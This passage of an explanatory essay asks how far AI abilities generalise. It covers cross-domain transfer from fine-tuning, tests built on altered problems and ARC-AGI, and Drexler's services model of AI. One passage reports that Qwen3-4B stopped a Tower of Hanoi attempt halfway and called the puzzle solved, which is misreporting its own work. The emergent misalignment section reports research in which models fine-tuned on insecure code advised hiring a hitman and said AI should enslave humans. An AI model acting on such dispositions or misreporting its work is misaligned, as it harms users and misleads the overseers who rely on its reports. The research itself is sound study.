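| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24.4 points, and training on conversation raised it by 23.8, so mathematics in particular contributed only 0.6 points. Even on MATH500, a mathematics test, training on conversation produced more than 90% of the gain that training on mathematics did.

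Better formatting explains little of this, at least in mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of the original model's MATH500 answers combined correct reasoning with a badly formatted result. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after either kind of training. Most of the improvement in mathematics and code also appeared after only 1,000 prompts, which is very little material for learning either subject. The training probably made the model use reasoning skills it already had.

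The same short training improved performance in several fields, which is still evidence of generality. But it may have improved a habit, such as working carefully through the steps, rather than knowledge of mathematics or programming. The conversation prompts also covered many subjects, so some may have given the model practice at code or arithmetic.

Conversational ability depended more on direct training. When Yin and colleagues used the preference-trained network to score answers to the mathematics prompts, the model scored only 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2 after training on conversation. Most of the gap therefore came from the prompts, not the scoring method.

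### Which fields help which

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared the effects of training on six fields, with 3,000 examples for each. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved mainly after training on the same task. The pattern was much the same in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

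Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. The pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so later training on any task that requires reasoning could bring out the models' existing skills in those subjects. The data included much less of the other three, so the models had to learn them. This fits Yin's results, but it remains a hypothesis because Cheng and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data.

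Transfer also depends on the difficulty of the tests and of the training problems. In Cheng's experiments, training in other fields readily improved scores on easier tests of mathematics and code, but helped much less on harder ones. Training on harder problems could also reduce transfer. A model trained on harder mathematics scored 2.8 points higher on MATH500 than one trained on an unfiltered set, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a coding test.

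Training on one task often helps a second task more than training on the second helps the first. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested transfer between four domains, using guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy, which may differ from accuracy itself. It found improvements in nine of the twelve ordered pairs. Training on mathematics helped every other domain, but mathematics was the hardest to improve by training on other domains. SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varied sharply with the training domain, and warned that training on a domain the model learns quickly may do little for the others.

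In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, models trained on games hardly got better at games, but their algebra scores improved by 21.8%. The researchers suggest that skill at satisfying constraints transferred. It's hard to see how a model could transfer a skill it barely acquired, so a more general effect of practice may explain the result better.

### Negative transfer and apparent forgetting

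Training in one field can also greatly reduce performance in another. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's average score on two programming tests fell from 67.5 to 29.6.

A loss that large means the two tasks have something in common inside the network. If each skill had weights entirely to itself, practising Countdown would leave programming alone. But the shared part might only control the form of the answer. Li and colleagues found several signs of this:

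- When they started from a version of the model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, Countdown lowered the programming average only from 72.9 to 70.5.
- After training on a different set of mathematics problems, the original model's score rose from 70 to 82 on HumanEval but fell from 65 to 39 on MBPP, although both tests ask for short Python programs.
- Training on code lowered several scores in other fields, partly because the model's answers no longer had the form that the marking software expected.

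A model that scores poorly on one task after training on another may still have the skill, and a differently worded prompt or a little more training may recover it. This makes no practical difference to a user who gets a bad answer, but it matters for working out how the network stores its skills.

Training on either puzzles or mathematics, however, improved performance on the other. Training on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars raised the original model's MATH500 score from 56.4 to 68.4. Again, Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the same model before training, so some of the 12 points may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the puzzles.

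### Emergent misalignment

A striking example of transfer involves unwanted behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments first reported in February 2025 in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

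A model fine-tuned to write insecure code did so more than 80% of the time, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. When a user complained about her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers, excluding incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, notes that experts surveyed before the original publication had found the result highly unexpected.

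Betley and colleagues used three controls. A model trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone couldn't explain the effect. A model trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. The third model was trained on the same insecure programs, but the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. It also showed no similar misalignment. This control is the most informative because it changes only the context of the code. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intention behind the responses matters, and not only their content.

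The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, but close to zero for some weaker models. Other researchers found the effect in openly available models of many sizes, and the rate rose with size in most of the model families they tested. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, instead of code, also produced misaligned answers, up to 40% of the time.

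Training a model to continue number sequences can make it give misaligned answers to other questions. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences, then trained a fresh copy on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The new model gave some misaligned answers, but mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Similarly, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when they had to answer in the form of Python code. The effect therefore extends beyond the training task but varies with format, so tests that use only one format may miss it.

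Emergent misalignment also appeared in a model that had only been through pretraining, so it doesn't depend on the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and harmless. That model replied to everything with code, so the researchers put their questions inside a programming task. They warn that its exact rates of misalignment are unreliable because the line between insecure code and misaligned code is blurry.

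Most later work supports the idea that a few internal features influence many kinds of harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. Other researchers found directions in a model's internal activity that they could add or remove to change how often it gave misaligned answers.

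Turner and colleagues showed how small the necessary change can be. They produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter, which leaves a layer's weights W as they are and adds a correction. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + (v · x)u

where u and v are two lists of numbers that training adjusts. The adapter can only add more or less of the single direction u. That leaves no room for separate lessons about murder, medicine and politics. The model must already have been able to produce all those answers, and the adapter must have made it more likely to do so.

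How the effect spreads also seems to depend on the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used that activity to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterward. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions.

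Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that models have shared dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way across many subjects. It is much weaker evidence of shared skills, because the model fine-tuned to write bad code used its existing knowledge of medicine and politics differently rather than becoming better at those subjects. Pretraining may encourage shared dispositions because the likely next words of a text depend on who is writing, whatever the subject. For example, an author who is malicious when writing about software will probably also be malicious when writing about marriage.

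The gains from reinforcement learning may work similarly. If a few thousand conversation prompts make a model reason more carefully, its mathematics and code can both improve without the model learning anything about one from the other. Both effects are also fairly easy to produce. According to Betley and colleagues, a small number of harmless examples noticeably reduced the misalignment, even when they came from a different field.

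### What do separate training environments suggest?

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which use software to carry out tasks. This training takes place in simulated environments with tools, data and an automatic check of the result. Epoch AI cited the industry's spending on these environments as part of its case that models' abilities are separate. If practice with accounting software taught a model to handle insurance claims, a developer would have less reason to pay for an insurance environment.

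Experiments with single environments give this argument some support. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Some of what they learned transferred, but they performed much better in the environment where they had trained. One model's score at shopping on a simulated website fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it trained in BabyAI, a simple simulated world of rooms and objects. The model often failed to use the actions that the new environment allowed.

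*Gym-V* (2026), which tests models that process images, similarly found that training on one multi-turn game mostly helped with that game and sometimes harmed performance on another. On single-turn tasks, however, training on a broad category often improved results in other categories, while training on a narrow one could make them worse.

The usual reply is that broad practice produces general skill, much as pretraining on many subjects did. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes how to train an open model, offers recent evidence. The model's developers trained it on about 2,000 tasks from a collection that covers 1,000 synthetic environments. In one environment, which imitates a music streaming service, a task is to make a playlist of an artist's most popular songs. After this training, the model's scores rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas and 9.8 on Tau2-Retail, two tests of tool use that weren't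 part of the collection.

That comparison has no control that received equal training in only a few environments, so it doesn't show that variety caused the gains. Cheng and colleagues compared models trained on all six fields together with models trained on a single field. The mixed models usually did at least as well in each field as the model trained on that field alone. But they trained on 18,000 examples, compared with 3,000 for each single-field model, and their examples covered every field in question. The result shows that the fields interfered little with one another, but not that a model could skip training on one of them.

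The choice of training environments may matter as well as their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents transferred better to unseen environments when the training environments contained richer information about their current state and required more complex planning.

Weak transfer from each environment is also compatible with strong transfer from many. Suppose training in one environment raises performance by ten points on its own task and by half a point on every other office task. An experiment with one environment would make the training look narrow. But if the small gains added up, 40 environments would raise performance by 20 points on a task that had no environment of its own. Real gains would probably overlap and add up to less, and some would be negative. A developer could still sensibly buy a 41st environment for the ten points it would add on its own task.

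The spending is therefore weak evidence that skills are separate, but better evidence that direct practice still improves performance, which agrees with most of the experiments. A more informative experiment would give two copies of a model the same amount of practice, one in 40 environments and the other in 400, then test both on office software that neither had used.

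## Do models cope with altered and unfamiliar problems?

Training experiments show whether practice at one task affects another, but they require access to a model's weights or its developer's help. A simpler test, which anyone can run in a chat window, is to change a familiar problem while keeping its logic and see whether the model can still solve it. From 2023 to 2025, this method produced the best behavioural evidence that language models rely on narrow skills. Much of that evidence no longer holds for newer models.

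### The same sum in base 9

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so "10" means nine. To add 75 and 48 in base 9, we start with the right-hand column. Five plus eight is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, seven plus four plus the carried 1 is twelve, which is nine plus three, so we write 13. The answer is 134, whereas in base 10 it would be 123.

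Column addition works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands the procedure can therefore do both. But a system that relies on rules such as "5 and 8 give a final 3", like those implemented by the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found, will get base 9 wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task in this way and gave them to four models. The table shows some results for GPT-4, the best of the four, when the researchers told it to work step by step.

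| Task | Change | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a program does | lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Logical deduction | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects on a map | north and south swapped | 98% | 71% |
| Placing objects on a map | map turned by 180° | 98% | 9% |

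A model might fail an altered task only because it misunderstood the change. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9 (20 comes after 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its trouble with base 9 addition.

GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that its accuracy depended on how often it had seen a base in training. But it could learn from examples, and its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked sums. Models that did well on the familiar version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that models both reason and recite, to different degrees on different tasks.

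Tom McCoy and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's accuracy depends on how familiar the answer is, as well as how familiar the task is. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The decoding steps are the same for both. In 2024, the group found the same pattern in o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, although o1 did much better overall.

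Another well-known alteration adds an irrelevant detail. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), researchers at Apple rewrote problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Someone who assumes every number in the problem matters might subtract the five and get 185. Adding such details made several models perform much worse.

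All these results come from models that developers replaced long ago, so they aren't evidence of current models' limits. Repeating the same tests on current models wouldn't settle much either. The kiwi problem has appeared in many articles, and a model that answers 190 today may simply have been trained on one of them.

### Contaminated tests

Researchers call a test contaminated when the model's training data contains the test problems or close copies of them. Such a test measures memory as well as skill. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

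When a model scores lower on a newer test, it can be hard to tell whether the new problems are harder or the old ones were in its training data (contamination). *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models did worse on the 2025 edition even though people did better on it. The 2025 problems were therefore probably not harder, and the models may have been trained on some of the 2024 problems.

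### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, who work at Apple, wanted problems whose difficulty they could increase without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

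2ⁿ − 1

moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. A short recursive procedure solves the puzzle at any size. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Even when the prompt contained the solution procedure, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

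One of two objections critics raised was that the models hit their token limit, since the answer had to list every move. This could explain failures on the largest puzzles. If a move takes ten tokens and the model writes the list twice, once in its working and once in its answer, 12 disks need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. But 8 disks need only about 5,000, and accuracy was already collapsing there. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this objection by rerunning the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so it wasn't the main cause of the failures.

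The other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some versions in the test have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, so a model's ability can't be judged by its failure on those versions. But Shojaee and colleagues also reported failures with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

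A small, steady error rate could also make accuracy collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.995, its chance of completing the puzzle is 0.995 to the power of the number of moves:

- 5 disks: 0.995³¹ ≈ 86%
- 8 disks: 0.995²⁵⁵ ≈ 28%
- 10 disks: 0.995¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.6%

Qwen3-4B, a small model, can follow the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi but occasionally makes mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a seven-disk attempt in which it made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one. It stopped at move 63 of the required 127 and reported the puzzle as solved.

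*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea that errors build up with length. Models received a rule for choosing which disk to move in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third disk. The disks also had random labels, so that a memorised list of moves wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased. On another long task, it fell along the curve that the paper's theory of errors predicted.

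But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at the same point in both, on average. The same model also nearly always completed a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The researchers suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, this comparison is better evidence of narrowness than the collapse that made the paper famous, because the models failed at the shorter puzzle.

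More recent models still have trouble with long chains of exact steps when they have to work entirely in text. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus on problems built from circuits of adjustable depth. At depth 15, Sol solved ten out of ten and Opus six. At depth 127, each solved three out of 100. At depth 255, Sol solved one out of 100 and Opus none.

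Both models solved all ten of the shallow problems when they could write and run code. On deep problems, they succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts with code, compared with about 1% without it. So the models could work out what to do and express it as a program, but could not reliably carry out hundreds of steps themselves. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere if they wrote out 1,023 moves by hand, so such a mistake doesn't show a lack of understanding.

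### The ARC puzzles

The tests described so far start from familiar tasks. ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019, instead gives each puzzle its own rule. This fits his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills.

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows examples of small colored grids, with an input and an output in each, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. A puzzle typically comes with two to six examples, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Suppose the first input has a red block of six cells and a blue block of two, and its output has only the red block. The second input has a green block of four cells and a red block of three, and its output has only the green block. The rule is to keep the largest block, whatever its color. The next puzzle might involve objects that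 fall as if under gravity.

People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes two people who scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of version 1 and between them solved every one. For version 2, the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, out of at most ten who tried.

AI scores on version 2 rose quickly. The best entry in the foundation's 2025 competition, which ended in November, scored 24%. Competition entries run under strict limits on computing power, so commercial models without those limits could do better. By March 2026, The Decoder was describing both versions as effectively saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. It attributed this largely to software built around the models.

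But a model doesn't have to be general-purpose to score well. Cognizant, an IT company, says it trained a network of just 75 million weights only on ARC data, and that the network solved about 76% of the public version 1 puzzles and about 17% of the version 2 puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public version 2 puzzles. Its makers supplied pattern-matchers based on the kinds of knowledge the puzzles require. ARC scores are therefore evidence of adaptability only if the developer hasn't built in or trained for the tricks the puzzles use, as Chollet warned from the start.

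### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The foundation, ARC Prize, tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed 60% of the games. The claim that humans score 100% is also misleading, because although people can solve every game, an individual may miss some levels or need more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the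 public games.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A language model has no memory between actions, so the harness has to give it a record of what has happened. Suppose the model presses a blue button, sees a door open and works out in its private reasoning that blue buttons open doors. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after the action, so the model keeps the discovery only if it writes it in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and, when the record becomes too long,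 replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
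| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored almost the same at every effort setting. Even with no reasoning effort, it did much better than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The two headline figures use different effort settings, but this makes little difference, because the gap at maximum effort is still almost 36 points.

The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with Opus 5 or Sol, because it comes from a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the same harness, the record rose from 7.8% to 30.2% to 62.7%, which is still a large increase in a few months.

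The 99.9% measures how well Astra performs with the kind of memory it has in normal use. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with only its notes, but the human testers didn't have their thoughts erased after every move, so the adapter's conditions are closer to theirs. According to ARC Prize, the adapter also supplies no information about the games.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need less experience to learn the games, even after AI systems could finish them. It called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

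Official scores may have understated how well other models can play these games. OpenAI found in July that keeping Sol's reasoning and adding compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. If that result holds up on comparable games, much of the rise from 30.2% to 99.9% reflects better memory management rather than better models.

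### Jaggedness

Researchers call a model's abilities jagged when it does hard tasks well but fails at others that look similar or easier. Mitchell argues that this is a basic difference between language models and people. Someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can almost certainly solve a school problem about kiwis, but we can't safely assume the same of a model. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," and called the problem fundamental.

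Jaggedness is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmark scores, because those correlations come from comparing models with one another. Suppose every model does worse on kiwi problems than on competition mathematics, and better models do better at both. Scores on the two tests will then correlate strongly, even though every model has a mix of strengths and weaknesses that would look bizarre in a person.

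The usual reply is that people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of tasks. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes, at least at first. Musicians asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key often recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. Wu and colleagues accept that people may do worse on altered tasks when time is short, but expect them to manage with enough time to think and correct themselves. They didn't test people, so this remains a hypothesis.

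This reply addresses the claim that a general system must be equally good at everything, but not Mitchell's complaint about prediction. People's weak spots are familiar, so an employer knows roughly what a qualified accountant will find difficult. Users have less experience of where models fail, and each new model may fail in different places.

Sutskever's claim is harder to judge because it could mean two things. If it means that models can't work out unfamiliar rules as quickly as people, Astra's results count heavily against it, at least for games of this kind. If it means that models need far more training than people to become that capable, the results hardly affect it, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a new game but not the text and practice it had beforehand. People also start with years of experience, including with video games, though they have read only a tiny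 fraction of the text a language model is trained on.

### Better generalisation or wider coverage?

Scores on altered and unfamiliar problems have risen because models have become better at handling novelty, because fewer of the problems are new to them, or both. A developer that sees its model fail in base 9 can generate a million base-9 sums to train it on. After March 2026, developers could study 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and build thousands of similar ones for training. Astra's scores come from hidden games that weren't among the 25, so it can't have simply memorised published solutions, but it may still have trained on similar games.

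One way to separate the explanations is to test an old and a new model on three versions of a task: the familiar one, an altered one that was public before the new model was trained, and an altered one created afterwards. For addition, the last might be base 9 with the digits in a scrambled order. The numbers below are made up.

| | Familiar | Published alteration | New alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
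| Old model | 98% | 39% | 38% |
| New model, if only coverage improved | 99% | 95% | 42% |
| New model, if generalisation improved | 99% | 95% | 93% |

Only the new alteration can distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same improvement on the familiar and published versions. The new alteration has to be about as hard as the published one. Comparing the old model's scores on the two helps to check this, and testing people with plenty of time could provide a second check. The test works only once, because developers may train on it after publication.

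OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data probably included a lot about the first game. A result from one game, with no older model for comparison, also can't show how much generalisation has improved.

Even when an alteration is new to a model, success on the altered problem doesn't show how the model acquired the ability to handle it. Training on many kinds of problem may itself improve generalisation. Researchers could test this with games, as with office environments, by comparing practice on a few kinds with the same amount of practice on many.

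## Can a set of narrow tools do the work of one general model?

A system can do a wide range of tasks even if none of its parts can handle unfamiliar problems. An engineer could connect a translator, a code generator and a contract summariser to one text box, then keep adding tools until the system covered most of what people ask of a language model. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI as a whole would develop in roughly this way.

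### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler expected advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He argued against picturing it as a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources and time.

His main example is translation. A translator may need a deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate well, but the job is always to turn one text into another. A service with a narrow task may therefore still have broad knowledge.

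Drexler thought specialisation had lasting advantages. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers who learned their subjects separately, because organic chemistry and financial management depend very little on each other. Merging their daily work would gain nothing, and he expected the same of machines. "Generality is a challenge, not a default," he wrote, and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge.

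The collection also has to handle new tasks, so some services would develop others. If no translator could handle leases in Basque, a development service would gather data, train a translator and test it. The collection could then adapt even if no single service could, although the first task of each new kind would take a long time. Drexler considered such a collection to be general intelligence in its own right.

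To match tasks to services, he suggested representing both as lists of numbers and choosing the service whose list points in the direction closest to the task's. A common measure is cosine similarity,

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

where q is the task's list and k is the service's. Suppose the three numbers in each list stand for French, law and programming, and the task of summarising a French lease in English is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The translator, at (1, 0, 0), scores 0.8. The contract summariser, at (0, 1, 0), scores 0.6, and the code generator scores 0. This correctly rules out the code generator. But the job needs both of the other tools, in the right order, and similarity scores alone don't supply a plan.

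### Tasks that don't divide neatly

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

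One reason is that many tasks don't split into separate parts. Ngo's example was his own essay. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing.

Even the lease can cause trouble, because French leases call the tenant "le preneur", literally "the taker". If the translator outputs "the taker", the summariser receives only that English phrase and may not be able to identify who has to give notice. The engineer can fix this by passing the original along with the translation, but then the summariser has to be able to process French.

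Ngo claimed that people are bad at deciding what a system's modules should be, and that systems which learn their own internal divisions usually beat those with human-designed ones. This doesn't rule out a general system with modules. Drexler's proposal, however, needs services with known tasks. Without that requirement, Ngo pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

He also argued that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If services need similar faculties too, building those faculties once, in a single system, would be more efficient. How much more efficient depends on how much of a network different skills can share, and the evidence from inside networks is mixed. Different languages use many of the same parts of a network, but addition and science questions rely on largely different neurons.

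Finally, something has to choose the services and combine them. Doing this for arbitrary tasks requires a broad understanding of the world and plans that may run for months, so the manager could itself be the kind of general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the manager into bounded services as well. They would then disagree about how well a divided manager performs, which is an empirical question.

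Some of the history supports Drexler's view. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, part of a later debate, Ngo started from the observation that AI systems had met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

### Pressure towards agents

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, made a related suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that such tools will lose out to agents, which act on their own conclusions.

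The first argument is economic. If a person has to approve every action, the person limits the speed of the whole process. Let h be the share of the time that the person takes, and suppose the rest becomes s times faster. The overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Gwern's example is a trading program in which the human overseer accounts for half the delay. Making the software 100 times faster then speeds up the process only 1.98 times, and no software improvement can make it more than twice as fast unless the person is removed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where humans played with computer help, Gwern writes, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the programs suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided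 games.

The second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system acts when it chooses which data to learn from, how long to compute and which software to consult, and one that learns to choose well will give better answers. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by declining to act. Gwern adds that this requires the agent to have had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

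Language models support this second argument only in part. They acquired most of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, without taking actions. But developers have since improved them a great deal with reinforcement learning and increasingly train them to use software.

Neither argument is directly about generality. An agent can be narrow, as AlphaGo Zero is when it chooses its own moves but can only play Go, and a general-purpose model can be limited to answering questions. Drexler also allowed services to be agents, as long as their tasks were bounded. The pressure Gwern describes leads to general systems mainly where the work is varied. An agent that runs a small firm's office will meet tasks that nobody listed in advance, and the firm gains little if the agent has to stop and wait for a new service each time.

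### What Drexler got right

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written four years later, argues that the report's main omission was the foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

The essay makes the point with invented costs. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a developer can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. For n tasks, in billions of dollars, the totals are

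separate systems: 1,000n
one general model: 999 + n

The costs are equal for one task, but for ten tasks the separate systems cost $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion. Hardly anyone would build the separate systems, so many tasks would be automated soon after the general model existed, instead of gradually, one after another.

Specialisation can still save money later, because a large general model costs more to run than a small specialised one. If turning a general model into a small translator costs $1 million and saves a tenth of a cent per page, the savings cover that cost after a billion pages. The translator is as narrow as Drexler expected, but it is made from a general model and may have the same faults.

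Drexler's report was wrong about how developers would achieve a broad range of abilities. He thought it natural to combine diverse, relatively narrow networks, and practice at the time supported him, since recognising faces and labelling photographs required different networks. Today a single model can do both and translate as well. Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought.

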